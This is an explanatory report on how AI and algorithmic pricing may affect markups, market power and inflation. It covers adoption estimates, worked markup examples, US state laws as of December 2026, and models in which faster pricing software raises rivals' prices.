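# How AI-driven pricing may change market power and inflation

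## What AI pricing is and the economic terms needed to judge it

AI pricing is the use of software that learns from data to set prices, or to recommend them to a person who makes the final choice. It is a branch of algorithmic pricing, which *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) defines as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices". Airlines, hotels, landlords, online shops and petrol stations use some version of it. Competition authorities became interested because software that monitors rivals closely might keep prices high without any agreement between the firms. Central banks are concerned that if software changes how often and how far firms move their prices, it may also change how inflation responds to a shock or to a rise in interest rates.

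### What goes in and what comes out

Every pricing algorithm uses a rule to turn data into a price. The data may describe the market (stock, rivals' prices, the weather, the hour of the day) or the customer (past purchases, browsing, age). The simplest rules are one line long. *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), a discussion paper from Canada's Competition Bureau, gives the example of an online seller of a singer's memorabilia whose program raises the price once the number of buyers passes a certain level.

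More elaborate software, as described in the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), first estimates demand and how strongly buyers would react to a different price. It then predicts how each candidate price would affect revenue, profit or market share, allowing for rivals' likely responses, and applies the best one, often in real time.

Which price is "best" depends on the goal the seller picks. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024), a survey of the firms that sell pricing software to online merchants, describes one product that lets the user choose between selling stock quickly and earning more on each unit. A seller with a full warehouse may well want a lower price.

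AI pricing software either sets a price or suggests one that a manager can reject, though it is unclear how many do. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports developers' claim that a large majority of their customers let the software run without human intervention, but developers have an obvious reason to say so.

### Four kinds of pricing software

Fixed rules are the most familiar kind. A railway charges more in the rush hour until somebody changes the fares. Online, a rule can combine several conditions. Calzolari and Hanspach reproduce a rule from a tool named Prisync that sets the price 5 euros above the cheapest competitor's, but never below cost plus 5 euros. If a seller's headphones cost 30 euros and the cheapest rival charges 40, the program charges 45. If the rival drops to 28, the first condition would give 33, which is below the minimum of 35, so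 the program charges 35.

Market-responsive pricing ties the price to current demand, capacity or rivals' prices. In *This time it's personal*, an article for the Bank of England, Lombardelli and Patel (2026) mention theme parks that have moved from separate weekday and weekend prices to prices that depend on the number of tickets already sold. A ticket for a wet Saturday can then cost less than one for a sunny Tuesday if fewer have been sold.

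With personalised pricing, the price depends on who is buying. Supermarket loyalty cards are a common example, since a shopper with the card pays less for the same jar of coffee than one without it. More ambitious versions try to estimate each customer's willingness to pay, which is the most that person would pay for the product. The Competition Bureau gives the hypothetical example of a hotel that shows a frequent business traveller a room at $300 and a bargain-hunter a different room at $200, or $175 without the right to cancel. Because the rooms differ, it is hard to tell how much of the price gap comes from personalisation.

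Systems that learn by trial start with a goal and few rules. A petrol station's software might add a cent one morning, record how many litres it sells and what the station across the road does, and then use the more profitable price more often. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning. The trials cost money because some of the prices will be bad, and Calzolari and Hanspach note that developers often do part of the training in a simulated market first. Some software learns without experimenting, by fitting a model of demand to past sales and charging the price that does best in that model.

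These kinds of pricing overlap because "market-responsive" and "personalised" describe the data the price responds to, while "fixed rules" and "learning by trial" describe where the pricing rule comes from. For example, a loyalty discount may follow a rule that a manager wrote or a model that has estimated every cardholder's habits, and only the second is AI pricing. The Bank of England's survey of firms defines market-responsive pricing as the use of algorithms "including" AI, so a firm that answers yes may be using a simple algorithm without AI.

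### From airline seats to language models

American Airlines began research on managing the revenue from its seats in the early 1960s, according to *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992). The problem became urgent after the United States deregulated air travel in 1978. The airline wanted to fill empty coach seats with holidaymakers at a discount while still charging business travellers the full fare for the same seats. It therefore attached conditions to the cheap tickets that business travellers would not accept, such as a Saturday night away.

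The historian Guillaume Yon describes what followed in *Marketplace Engineers at Work* (2024). For every flight, up to a year ahead, an analyst had to choose how many seats to sell at each fare. Too many cheap seats would crowd out late-booking business passengers, and too few would leave the plane half empty. Connecting flights multiplied the combinations, and hundreds of newly hired analysts could not keep up. DINAMO, the system that automated the job, was fully running in 1988. It forecast bookings in each group of fares from past records and divided the seats accordingly, but it did not set the fares. Customers saw the price rise when the cheap seats sold out. American Airlines put the gain from its models at $1.4 billion over three years.

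Online marketplaces later made automatic pricing available to small sellers. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) tracked best-selling products in 2014 and 2015 and found 543 sellers whose prices followed a target, such as the lowest price on offer, too closely for coincidence. The paper also describes an earlier case in which two competing programs, reacting to each other, raised the price of a used textbook to $23 million. By 2024, Calzolari and Hanspach had counted 185 repricing tools from 130 firms, some of which cost a few dozen euros a month.

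Machine learning spread through petrol retailing in the 2010s. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) date the first European sale they know of to 2011, when the Danish chain OK Benzin bought a system from the firm a2i. According to its published description, the program collects the station's own prices and sales along with rivals' prices, traffic and weather. A neural network, a model that finds patterns in past data, relates these to results. The program then sets the next price, and the cycle repeats.

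The newest pricing tool is the language-model agent, a general-purpose model like ChatGPT that a seller instructs in ordinary words to set prices. The seller doesn't have to write pricing rules or train a model. Spann and colleagues report experiments in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in simulated markets.

### Markup and margin

Complaints that software makes things more expensive are usually about price relative to cost. Economists measure this in two easily confused ways. The markup is the price divided by marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The margin is the price minus the cost per unit, either in money or as a share of the price.

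The best-known estimate in this field comes from a study of German petrol stations. Clark and Ershov, who wrote the study with two colleagues, report in a summary of it that adopting pricing software raised margins by roughly 15%. That is a rise in margins, not in the price of petrol. *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, a post by Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy on the Bank of England's staff blog, cites the estimate as the result of a "cross-country" study, although the data are German only.

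Suppose a station buys a litre for 92 cents and sells it for 100, leaving tax aside. If its margin then rises by 15%:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale cost | 92.0 cents | 92.0 cents | none |
| Margin in money | 8.0 cents | 9.2 cents | +15% |
| Price | 100.0 cents | 101.2 cents | +1.2% |
| Margin as a share of the price | 8.0% | 9.1% | +1.1 points |
| Markup | 1.087 | 1.100 | +1.2% |

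If cost stays the same, the percentage rise in the price equals the percentage rise in the margin multiplied by the margin's share of the price. A 15% rise in a margin that makes up 8% of the price therefore raises the price by 1.2% (15% × 0.08). The effect is larger when the margin is a larger share of the price. A hotel that charges 100 euros for a room and spends 20 on the extra guest has a margin of 80 euros, so a 15% rise in the margin raises the price by 12%, to 112 euros.

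The petrol study's figures fit the pattern. Its 2021 draft reports that margins rose by about 9%, or 0.8 cents a litre, while prices rose by 0.6 cents, well under 1% of the price of a litre.

Marginal cost is unusually easy to estimate for petrol, because wholesale prices are available daily and fuel is most of what another litre costs the station. Most firms' accounts don't show marginal cost, so economists have to infer it. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Markups Driving the Ups and Downs of Inflation?* (2024) infers it from the share of revenue that an industry spends on its inputs. If that share falls while the method of production stays the same, the markup must have risen. This conclusion depends on the assumption about production, which an industry could easily violate by changing how it operates, perhaps by adopting AI for tasks other than pricing.

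### Why prices stay put, and what happens when they move

A café may charge the same for a cup of coffee all year while its beans get more expensive every month. Economists call this price stickiness. One cause is the menu cost, which is what a firm spends to change a price. The name comes from printing new menus, but the cost also includes the work of deciding on the new price.

Spann and colleagues describe 225 gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums whose owner changed prices at most twice a year because of the work involved, including printing tags. Electronic shelf labels then let the shops change a price with a click, and shops that put the labels on more of their range changed prices more often. The data come from Evo, the consultancy that proposed the labels and employs one of the paper's co-authors, though the finding is hardly surprising. Prices remained somewhat sticky because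 managers chose to limit how often they could change in a week and how far they could go up or down.

Pass-through is the share of a change in a firm's costs that ends up in its price, and how quickly it gets there. If wholesale petrol rises by 10 cents and the pump price rises by 6 cents within a week and by 10 within a month, pass-through is 60% after a week and complete after a month. Complete pass-through in cents still lowers the markup when costs rise. When the cost of the station in the table rises from 92 to 102 and its price rises from 100 to 110, its markup falls from 1.087 to 1.078. It would have to charge almost 111 to keep its original markup.

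Price stickiness affects the slope of the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and how much of its capacity the economy is using. When spending picks up and most firms leave their prices alone, they serve the extra customers, so output rises, inflation barely changes and the curve is flat. When firms reprice immediately, more of the extra spending goes into higher prices and the curve is steep. A steep curve means inflation rises more in a boom, but the central bank can then bring it down with less lost output and fewer lost jobs. Savagar and colleagues expect pricing software to steepen the curve. Lombardelli and Patel accept the reasoning but see little evidence that the slope has changed so far.

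### A higher price level is not higher inflation

The price level is how high prices are, and inflation is how fast they are rising. *How Much Have Record Corporate Profits Contributed to Recent Inflation* (Glover, Mustre-del-Río and von Ende-Becker, 2023), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, calculates the growth of a firm's price as the growth of its marginal cost plus the growth of its markup.

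If costs grow by 2% a year and markups stay constant, prices also grow by 2%. If, in one year, every firm in the economy raises its markup by 1.2%, as the petrol station did, inflation that year is 3.2%. The next year it returns to 2%, because the markup is higher but no longer rising. Customers still pay 1.2% more than they otherwise would for as long as the higher markup lasts, but this no longer adds to inflation.

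If firms adopted the software gradually over ten years, the same increase would add about 0.12 percentage points to annual inflation, which would be very hard to detect in a monthly index. Lombardelli and Patel allow for a longer effect if firms keep finding new ways to use customer data. If each innovation lifted markups a little further, inflation would be higher for as long as the innovations continued.

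Markups may also rise sharply in some industries while barely changing across the whole economy. The San Francisco Fed found that during the American recovery from the pandemic, markups rose by more than 10% in industries such as motor vehicles and petroleum, while the economy-wide markup stayed roughly flat. Glover and colleagues, using a different method, found that markups grew by 3.4% in 2021, which could account for more than half of that year's 5.8% inflation. But they thought the timing and the pattern across industries fit firms raising prices ahead of expected cost increases better than growing monopoly power. A rise in measured markups during a period of inflation is therefore weak evidence of market power, and even weaker evidence about the effects of pricing software.

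Prices that change often need not be high either. British hotels change their room rates far more often than they did in 2005, yet Lombardelli and Patel find that those rates have risen about as much as the prices of other services. Judging the effect of AI pricing therefore means asking separately whether markups rise where firms adopt it, whether prices move faster when costs or demand change, and whether inflation across the whole economy behaves differently as a result.

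## How many firms use AI pricing, and which ones

Firms rarely disclose how they set prices, so nobody has a direct count of those that use AI. Economists in the Federal Reserve system used job advertisements and arrived at a US figure of 3% for 2025. The Bank of England asked firms directly, in a survey that ended in January 2026, and arrived at a UK figure of 21%. Both figures could be right because they measure very different things.

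### Counting job advertisements

*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses job advertisements that the data company Lightcast gathers from over 40,000 job boards and company websites, covering roughly 60–70% of all American job postings. An advertisement counts as an AI job posting if it contains a term from a fixed list of skills, such as machine learning, neural networks or text mining, and as an AI pricing job posting if the word "pricing" also appears in the title, the required skills or the description. Between 2010 and early 2024, 24,461 of the 2.7 million advertisements that mentioned pricing met both conditions.

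AI pricing jobs made up 0.12% of pricing jobs in 2010. Growth picked up after 2015, and the share reached 1.61% in 2021 before slipping to 1.34% in early 2024. *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (Avaradi, Liu and Zhao, 2026) extends the series to 2025 and finds a share of 3%. Part of this increase may come from a change in method, since the paper counts cloud computing as an AI skill and the earlier list of skills does not include it.

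AI pricing jobs have spread across more industries than AI jobs in general, which cluster in information, finance, manufacturing and business services. From 2016 to 2024 the AI share of pricing jobs was above 2.5% in transport, 2.2% in information and about 1.7% in finance. It was lower in construction, wholesale trade and health care. Avaradi and colleagues found that by 2025 AI pricing was also well established in education and health care.

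Over the same period, pricing jobs of every kind fell from 0.93% to 0.59% of all advertisements. Adams and colleagues suggest that AI displaced ordinary pricing staff, but this is doubtful because each new AI job would have had to replace about fifty others. AI pricing jobs grew by less than 0.01% of all advertisements, while other pricing jobs shrank by about 0.35%. Software can do the work of many people, but firms may also have handed pricing to outside vendors or worded their advertisements differently.

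To check the measure, Adams and colleagues compared it with the history of Uber, which has been unusually open about its pricing. Uber automated its surge prices in 2012, but its first job advertisements for AI pricing date from 2013, because engineers whose job descriptions did not mention pricing had done the early work. The measure therefore detected Uber's AI pricing about a year late. It would entirely miss a firm that moved its existing data scientists onto pricing.

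Counts of AI pricing jobs also include work that has little to do with shop prices. According to the Kansas City Fed bulletin *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026), the consultancy Deloitte posts more of these jobs than any other firm, presumably in part to work on its clients' prices. JPMorgan Chase ranks seventh. In the 2025 draft of their paper, Adams and colleagues list the bank's models for trading and valuing assets among its uses of AI pricing.

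The largest gap in the job-advertisement data is pricing software that firms buy. A merchant who pays a few dozen euros a month for one of the repricing tools that Calzolari and Hanspach counted has no reason to advertise for a machine-learning specialist. Job advertisements are therefore a better guide to who builds AI pricing than to who uses it, and they understate its use most among small firms.

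### Asking firms

Lombardelli and Patel report that from November 2025 to January 2026 the Bank of England asked over 1,600 firms whether they used pre-set pricing rules, market-responsive pricing or personalised pricing. Firms could name more than one. About 21% used market-responsive pricing and 31% expected to use it within a year, the largest planned increase of the three. Personalised pricing was already common in every consumer-facing sector, but mostly in simple forms such as loyalty cards.

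The survey also has weaknesses. A firm that answers "yes" to market-responsive pricing may not use AI, and the manager who fills in the form may not know whether a vendor's program learns from data. The 31% figure reflects plans, which firms can easily postpone.

### Why 3% and 21% can both be right

The American figure is a share of job advertisements, while the British one is a share of firms. A supermarket chain that posts 200 pricing jobs, two of which require machine learning, would have an AI share of 1% in the American data but would count as a user in the British survey.

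Counting American firms instead of job advertisements closes much of the gap. Among the listed companies that Adams and colleagues study, on average 17% had posted at least one AI pricing job by any given quarter, although AI's average share of their pricing jobs was only 1%. The share of firms depends heavily on the sample, and is 45% among those matched to daily share prices.

More of the difference comes from bought software and simple algorithms, which the British survey includes and the American series tries to exclude. The 3% is a poor measure of how many firms use AI pricing, though its growth is informative. The 21% is a fair estimate of the share of British firms that let algorithms respond to the market, but it is too high for the share that use AI to do so.

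### Which firms adopt, and how they fare

Adams and colleagues matched the advertisements to the accounts of 4,695 listed American companies to see which traits in 2010 predicted adoption of AI pricing by early 2024. Size was the strongest predictor, and a firm with twice the sales of an otherwise similar one was about seven percentage points more likely to adopt. More productive firms and those that spent more of their revenue on research also adopted more often. A high markup was a weak predictor.

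Part of the size effect comes from how adoption is measured. A firm counts as an adopter if it posts at least one AI pricing job, and a firm that posts thousands of jobs is more likely to post one. When Adams and colleagues instead used AI's share of a firm's pricing jobs, sales no longer predicted adoption, but productivity and research spending still did.

They then compared how much firms grew between 2010 and 2023 with how much their AI share rose. The table gives the extra growth over the whole period, in per cent, associated with each additional percentage point of AI share. The estimates account for the firm's industry and starting position, and "n.s." means an estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

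| | All firms | Smallest third | Middle third | Largest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1.14 | 0.40 (n.s.) | 1.75 | 3.18 |
| Employment | 0.88 | 0.18 (n.s.) | 0.75 (n.s.) | 2.98 |
| Assets | 1.20 | −0.10 (n.s.) | 2.09 | 2.86 |
| Markup | 0.26 | −0.15 (n.s.) | 1.19 | −0.20 (n.s.) |

The Kansas City Fed bulletin gives the employment figure as nearly 3%, but that estimate is only for the largest firms.

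The markup result is the one that matters for market power, but it is fragile. It is not statistically significant without controls for firms' starting positions, and it comes entirely from the middle third. It is also small. If AI's share of pricing jobs rose by three percentage points and the whole association were causal, markups would rise by less than 0.8% over thirteen years.

The markup measure is also rough. Adams and colleagues divide sales by the cost of goods sold, which typically excludes head-office staff and much of the spending on software. A firm that replaced shop-floor workers with data scientists could show a higher markup without changing its prices.

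### Share prices and interest rates

If AI pricing makes profits more sensitive to demand, the share prices of firms that use it should react more strongly to interest-rate news. Adams and colleagues measured the surprise in 81 Federal Reserve announcements between 2010 and 2019 by how far interest-rate futures moved in a 30-minute window around each one. They then compared how firms' share prices reacted that day.

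An unexpected interest rate cut of a quarter of a percentage point raised share prices by 2.5 to 3%. For a firm with an AI share of 15%, roughly Amazon's level, the rise was almost one percentage point larger. This larger rise appeared only among firms that sell close to the final consumer.

After announcements of surprise cuts, firms with more AI pricing did no better than others. But after surprise rises of the same size, a firm with Amazon's share lost about 1.7 points more. Adams and colleagues suggest that adopters have higher markups to lose when demand falls, which is a reasonable guess.

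These results are about what investors expect. Avaradi and colleagues looked at prices themselves and found that prices responded slightly more to interest rates in industries with more AI pricing.

### A firm that buys information about its customers

Adams and colleagues explain their findings with a model of a firm that has no rivals. It makes one product at a constant cost and can charge each customer a different price. It can see its customers' characteristics but does not know how they relate to demand. It can learn this by hiring ordinary pricing staff. It can also pay a fixed cost to start using AI, then hire specialists and buy computing power.

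At price *p*, customer *j* buys *z*ⱼ − *ηp* units. Here *z*ⱼ is the strength of that customer's demand and *η* is how quickly purchases fall as the price rises. If each unit costs *κ*, the most profitable price is

*p*ⱼ = E[*z*ⱼ] / 2*η* + *κ* / 2

where E[*z*ⱼ] is the firm's best estimate of *z*ⱼ.

Suppose *η* is 1, a unit costs 2, and half the customers have a *z* of 10 and the other half 14. A firm that cannot tell them apart uses the average *z* of 12 and charges everyone 7. It sells 3 units to each low-*z* customer and 7 to each high-*z* customer, for an average profit of 25 per customer. A firm that can tell them apart charges the two groups 6 and 8, sells 4 and 6 units per customer, and earns an average profit of 26 per customer.

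The average offered price is 7 in both cases, and total sales are the same. But revenue divided by cost rises from 3.5 to 3.6 because more units sell at the higher price. In this model, AI raises the markup without a general increase in prices, and the weaker customers pay less.

Firms with many customers adopt AI pricing first because their extra profit is more likely to cover its fixed cost. As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms follow. Adams and colleagues put the falling price of AI chips into the model and reproduced the rise in adoption, but they had chosen the model's other numbers to fit that rise, so the match is only weak evidence for the model.

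The model does worse on share prices. Adams and colleagues argue that knowing your customers is worth more when demand is strong, so a boom should favour firms that use more AI. But in the example, if every customer's *z* rises by 2, the uninformed firm earns 36 and the informed one 37, so the information is still worth 1. Their argument depends on a profit formula that multiplies the value of information by the strength of demand, but the demand curve they assume implies adding the two. Larger firms would still gain more money in a boom, but only because they have more customers.

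### Does adoption raise markups, or do successful firms adopt?

Adams and colleagues compare changes over thirteen years, which removes the effect of whatever stays constant about a firm, such as a famous brand. The comparison does not show which change came first, although they write that it lets them rule out reverse causality. A retailer whose sales took off in 2014 because of a popular product could have used the proceeds to hire data scientists in 2018, and the comparison would look the same. The Kansas City Fed bulletin goes further and says of firms that using AI for price discrimination "makes them larger and more profitable", which the data cannot establish.

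Some evidence points the other way. The links with growth remain when Adams and colleagues exclude finance, technology and business-services firms, when they drop the largest companies, and when they control for each firm's overall growth in AI hiring. So the results do not simply reflect the success of technology companies. Adams and colleagues also cite work by Corhay and others, who found that firms with more data scientists forecast their sales better and have higher markups, as would be expected if better information were the cause.

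The results for the largest firms are the main obstacle to a causal interpretation. In the model, bigger firms use more AI and therefore charge higher markups. In the data, AI is most strongly linked to sales growth among the largest firms, but it has no detectable link to their markups. These firms may use better pricing to win customers, or they may have grown for other reasons and hired AI staff as they grew.

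Successful firms clearly adopt more, which probably explains much of why adoption is linked to sales and jobs. The markup result for mid-sized firms is the best evidence in this data that adoption itself matters. To settle the question, researchers need prices and costs from before and after a known adoption date, which they have for a few industries, including petrol.

### Customers who think it unfair

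Lombardelli and Patel think reputation may hold back British firms more than technology does. They cite international research in which UK consumers were more likely than those elsewhere to call dynamic pricing unfair. In the Bank's own survey of households, 44% expected to pay more in coming years because some firms use technology to change their prices, and 8% expected to pay less.

Public disapproval does not always stop a firm from pursuing AI pricing. Uber's pricing drew heavy criticism in the press, and Adams and colleagues note that the company published nothing further about its pricing methods after 2019. But the AI share of its pricing jobs, which had surged after 2018, stayed high.

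### The law in late 2026

*Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, an overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, groups American state laws by the data they restrict. Some restrict rivals' data, out of fear that shared software helps firms coordinate. Litigation over the rent-setting company RealPage has heightened that fear. Others restrict customers' personal data, and legislators usually call prices based on it "surveillance pricing". The main rules at the start of December 2026 were as follows.

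| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | No shared pricing software that uses rivals' data as part of a conspiracy, and no coercing others to adopt its prices | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut | No rent-setting software that uses rivals' private data | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut | No personalised prices based on personal data in retail and delivery, with exceptions for many discounts | From July 2027 |
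| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge a customer more for untaxed food | In force since October 2026 |
| New Jersey | No grocery prices based on personal data, with exceptions for open discounts | From August 2027 |
| New Jersey | No new electronic shelf labels for one year | From February 2027 |
| New York State | Sellers must disclose when an algorithm used personal data to set a price | In force since November 2025 |
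| New York State | General ban on surveillance pricing, with exceptions for some discounts | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor |
| New York City | Ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices | Approved by the council in November 2026 |

Several of these could still change. Bolt (2026) reported on 1 December that New York's main business lobby wanted the governor to reject the state ban because it would also curb personalised discounts. The National Retail Federation lost its lawsuit against New York's disclosure law, and its appeal was pending in April, according to the legal overview *Surveillance Pricing* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) notes that in March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". In August the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator, proposed a policy under which hiding the use of personal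 data to set a price could break existing law, but it said it has no power to ban personalised pricing outright.

How much each law will slow adoption depends on its details. Maryland bans only higher prices for individuals, so a shop can still post a high price for everyone and give individual customers discounts. New Jersey's ban covers price differences in either direction, and customers there can sue for triple damages, according to *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) by FPF, a privacy policy think tank. The shelf-label pause could affect how often prices change more than it affects personalised pricing, since the labels show every shopper the same price. New York's legislators did not restrict the labels, according to Campbell's *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026).

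These laws don't cover most market-responsive pricing. For example, a cinema whose software raises every ticket price as seats fill up uses neither personal data nor rivals' data. A shop that buys a tool to track competitors' prices, and follows its advice without any agreement, probably also complies with California's law, though the courts haven't decided what counts as coercion. American legislators have therefore put the fewest restrictions on the type of pricing that British firms most expect to expand. No ban on personalised prices took effect before October 2026, so neither measure of adoption reflects the bans.

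Europe has relied more on disclosure and general competition law. Since 2022, EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell buyers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority has issued guidance on price transparency and on how competition law applies to pricing algorithms. Lombardelli and Patel think that fear of regulators may make firms more cautious. Electronic shelf labels, which New Jersey is about to pause, are already widespread in supermarkets in continental Europe.

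## How fast, rival-watching software can raise prices

In economic models, software that watches rivals' prices and reacts within the hour can weaken competition. When one seller can reprice faster than another, both may end up charging more, even without an agreement between them.

### A slow shop and a fast shop

In a simple example, two shops sell similar headphones, which cost them nothing. Each shop sells 12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) pairs a week. A cost per pair would raise every price below without changing the logic. A shop that raises its price by 1 euro loses two sales a week, one of which goes to its rival.

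Suppose both shops set their prices on Monday morning and keep them all week. If both charge 4, each sells 8 pairs and earns 32. A shop that moved alone to 4.30 or 3.70 would earn 31.8, so neither has a reason to move. Economists treat this as the competitive benchmark price, where no firm gains by changing its own price alone when all firms set prices at the same time.

Now one shop buys software that can reprice at any moment, while the other still changes its price only on Mondays. The fast shop waits for the slow shop's price, then sets its own most profitable price, which is 3 euros plus a quarter of the slow shop's price. The slow shop's owner knows that if she raises her price by 1 euro, the fast shop will raise its price by 25 cents, which sends a quarter of a sale back to her. She therefore loses 1.75 sales instead of two. Price cuts also become less attractive, because the fast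 shop lowers its price too before she has won many customers.

The slow shop's profit is now its price *p* times (15 − 1.75*p*), which is highest when *p* is about 4.29. The fast shop replies with 4.07. The slow shop earns about 32.1 and the fast one 33.2, so both earn more than before and their customers pay more.

This is a simple case of the model in Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023). In the full model, the slow firm also considers the customers who buy before the fast firm reacts. If customers arrive evenly through the week and the fast shop reprices once a day, the prices are 4.24 and 4.06. Repricing every hour raises them only to 4.28 and 4.07, so most of the effect comes from moving from weekly to daily repricing.

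The increase is larger when the products are closer substitutes. In Brown and MacKay's example, every sale that one firm loses by raising its price goes to the other, and the fast firm's instant reaction raises the slow firm's price by 50% and its own by 25%. The result requires that a firm's best price rises when its rival's does, which is usual but not universal for competing products.

The slow shop has little reason to catch up. If its software were as fast as its rival's, both shops would charge 4 again and the slow shop's profit would fall from 32.1 to 32. Brown and MacKay conclude that firms free to choose their speed will choose different ones. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) finds that a firm may similarly choose a program that learns slowly, because a fast learner would bring the rival's price down sooner. This can happen even when both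 programs are certain to reach the competitive price eventually.

### Why a promise to match can be worse

So far the fast shop has always charged whatever price is most profitable at that moment. Suppose its owner instead programs the software to match the slow shop's price exactly and cannot change the program. The slow shop now loses only one sale for each euro it adds to its price, because its rival's price always rises by the same amount. At a price of *p*, its profit is *p* × (12 − *p*), which is highest at 6, so it charges 6 and each shop earns 36. A monopolist who owned both shops would also charge 6.

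The program has to be binding, meaning the fast shop's owner cannot override it. Once the slow shop charges 6, the fast shop could earn 40.5 by dropping its price to 4.50, so an owner who could override the program would be tempted to. The slow shop would expect this and not charge 6 in the first place.

Binding rules can also keep prices high when both shops are equally fast. If each uses the formula "2 plus 0.6 times the rival's price", both charge 5 and earn 35, and neither gains by switching to another price or formula. Equal speed therefore restores the competitive price only if the firms make a new choice of price each time. Brown and MacKay show that formulas like this can support almost any price, which makes this part of their theory hard to test. They expect high prices because simulated firms that experimented with formulas mostly ended up charging high prices.

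### Five retailers and their allergy pills

Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine on the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without identifying them. Retailers A and B changed prices at all hours, C only in the early morning, and D and E just after midnight on Sundays. On an average day, A changed the prices of 37% of its products, while C changed less than 1%.

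The fast retailers also seemed to watch the slow ones. In the three days after D changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than it otherwise would have, and B did so 34% more often.

The table combines these observations with a simulation from the paper's 2021 draft. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the retailers' prices and market shares, then calculated what would happen if all five set prices at the same time.

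| Retailer | Can reprice | Actual price compared with A | Simulated price compared with A if all set prices together | Simulated effect of speed differences on markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | | | +4.5% |
| B | Within the hour | +6.6% | +2% | +10.1% |
| C | Daily | +9.6% | +8% | +5.1% |
| D | Weekly | +28% | +32% | +1.9% |
| E | Weekly | +33% | +36% | +1.7% |

On average, the speed differences raised markups by 5.2%. Prices rose by the same percentage because costs were the same in both simulations. The retailers' profits rose by 9.6%, and consumers lost 4.1% of their surplus, the gap between what a product is worth to them and what they pay.

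Retailer A is the fastest and the cheapest, but in the model even the fastest shop charges more than it would if all shops set prices at the same time. In the headphone example, the fast shop charges 4.07 and the slow one 4.29, so a customer who looks at both would call the fast shop the discounter. Without the software, both would have charged 4. *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, gives a similar example of a retailer whose program always charges $3 less than its rival. The competitive price might be $15, yet the two could settle at $20 and $17.

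The fourth column shows a weakness in the case against fast software. Brown and MacKay present the link between speed and price as a sign that their mechanism is at work. But in their simulation, D and E would be about a third more expensive than A even if all the retailers repriced at the same time, because the fitted model assigns D and E more customers who don't shop around. Speed explains some of the price gap between A and B but almost none of the gap between A and the weekly retailers.

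The 5.2% is an estimate of how large the effect would be if firms compete as the model assumes, which the simulation does not test. The estimate also relies on rough inputs, including Google searches as a stand-in for market shares. The quick reactions of A and B are better evidence because they show that the conditions for the mechanism exist, though not that the mechanism causes the slow retailers to charge more.

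### Algorithmic coercion

In the 2023 model, a fast firm simply makes the best of whatever its rival does. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, ask how much more it could earn by using its speed as a threat. They assume that:

- one firm's software sees its rival's price and reacts before the rival can change it again;
- the owner rarely reprograms the software, so its rule stays in force for many periods;
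- the slow rival knows the rule and maximises its profit in the current period only.

The last assumption rules out ordinary collusion, which works only if both firms care about future profits. The first two assumptions match what vendors offer. Brown and MacKay report that one vendor sells a basic version that reprices hourly and a premium version that reacts within 90 seconds.

The fast firm picks a target price for itself and one for its rival. If the rival charges its target, the software charges the fast firm's target. Otherwise, it charges the most profitable price given the rival's, which usually means undercutting the rival.

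In the headphone example, the fast shop's best rule is to charge 5.79 if the slow shop charges 6.37, and otherwise to charge 3 plus a quarter of the slow shop's price. If the slow shop doesn't charge 6.37, the best it can do is charge 4.29 and earn 32.1. It also earns 32.1 by charging 6.37, so it has no reason to refuse. This table compares the result with the earlier cases.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop earns | Fast shop earns |
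|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices together | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Fast shop makes its best reply | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Fast shop always matches | 6.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Fast shop coerces | 6.37 | 5.79 | 32.1 | 39.3 |

The slow shop now charges more than a monopolist would, which sends customers to the fast shop. Buyers end up slightly worse off than if the two shops had formed a cartel and both charged 6. The fast shop gets almost all of the extra profit.

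Prices can rise even if the rival doesn't understand the fast firm's strategy. Brown and MacKay also simulate a slow firm that ignores its competitor and keeps moving its price in whichever direction last raised its profit. The fast firm follows a simpler rule, always charging a fixed fraction of the slow firm's price, so the slow firm finds that raising its price increases its profit. When the fast firm reacts instantly, the prices settle at 1.73 and 1.60, compared with a competitive price of 1 and a cartel price of 2.

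### When coercion fails

Coercion works only if the fast shop is committed to its software's pricing rule. With the slow shop at 6.37, the fast shop would rather charge 4.59, which would earn it 42.2. If its owner can reprogram the software every week, the slow shop will expect the change, and the prices fall back to 4.29 and 4.07.

If the rival becomes equally fast, the threat disappears. A firm still committed to its price can lead at 4.29, with its rival following at 4.07, but it can't push the rival's price any higher. If the firm loses both its speed advantage and its commitment, both firms return to a price of 4.

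More rivals weaken coercion but don't end it. In Brown and MacKay's example, prices roughly double against one slow rival and are still 18% above the competitive level against ten. But the model fixes the number of rivals in each case, so high prices can't attract new sellers. On an online marketplace, where opening a shop is cheap, new sellers are probably the most serious obstacle to coercion.

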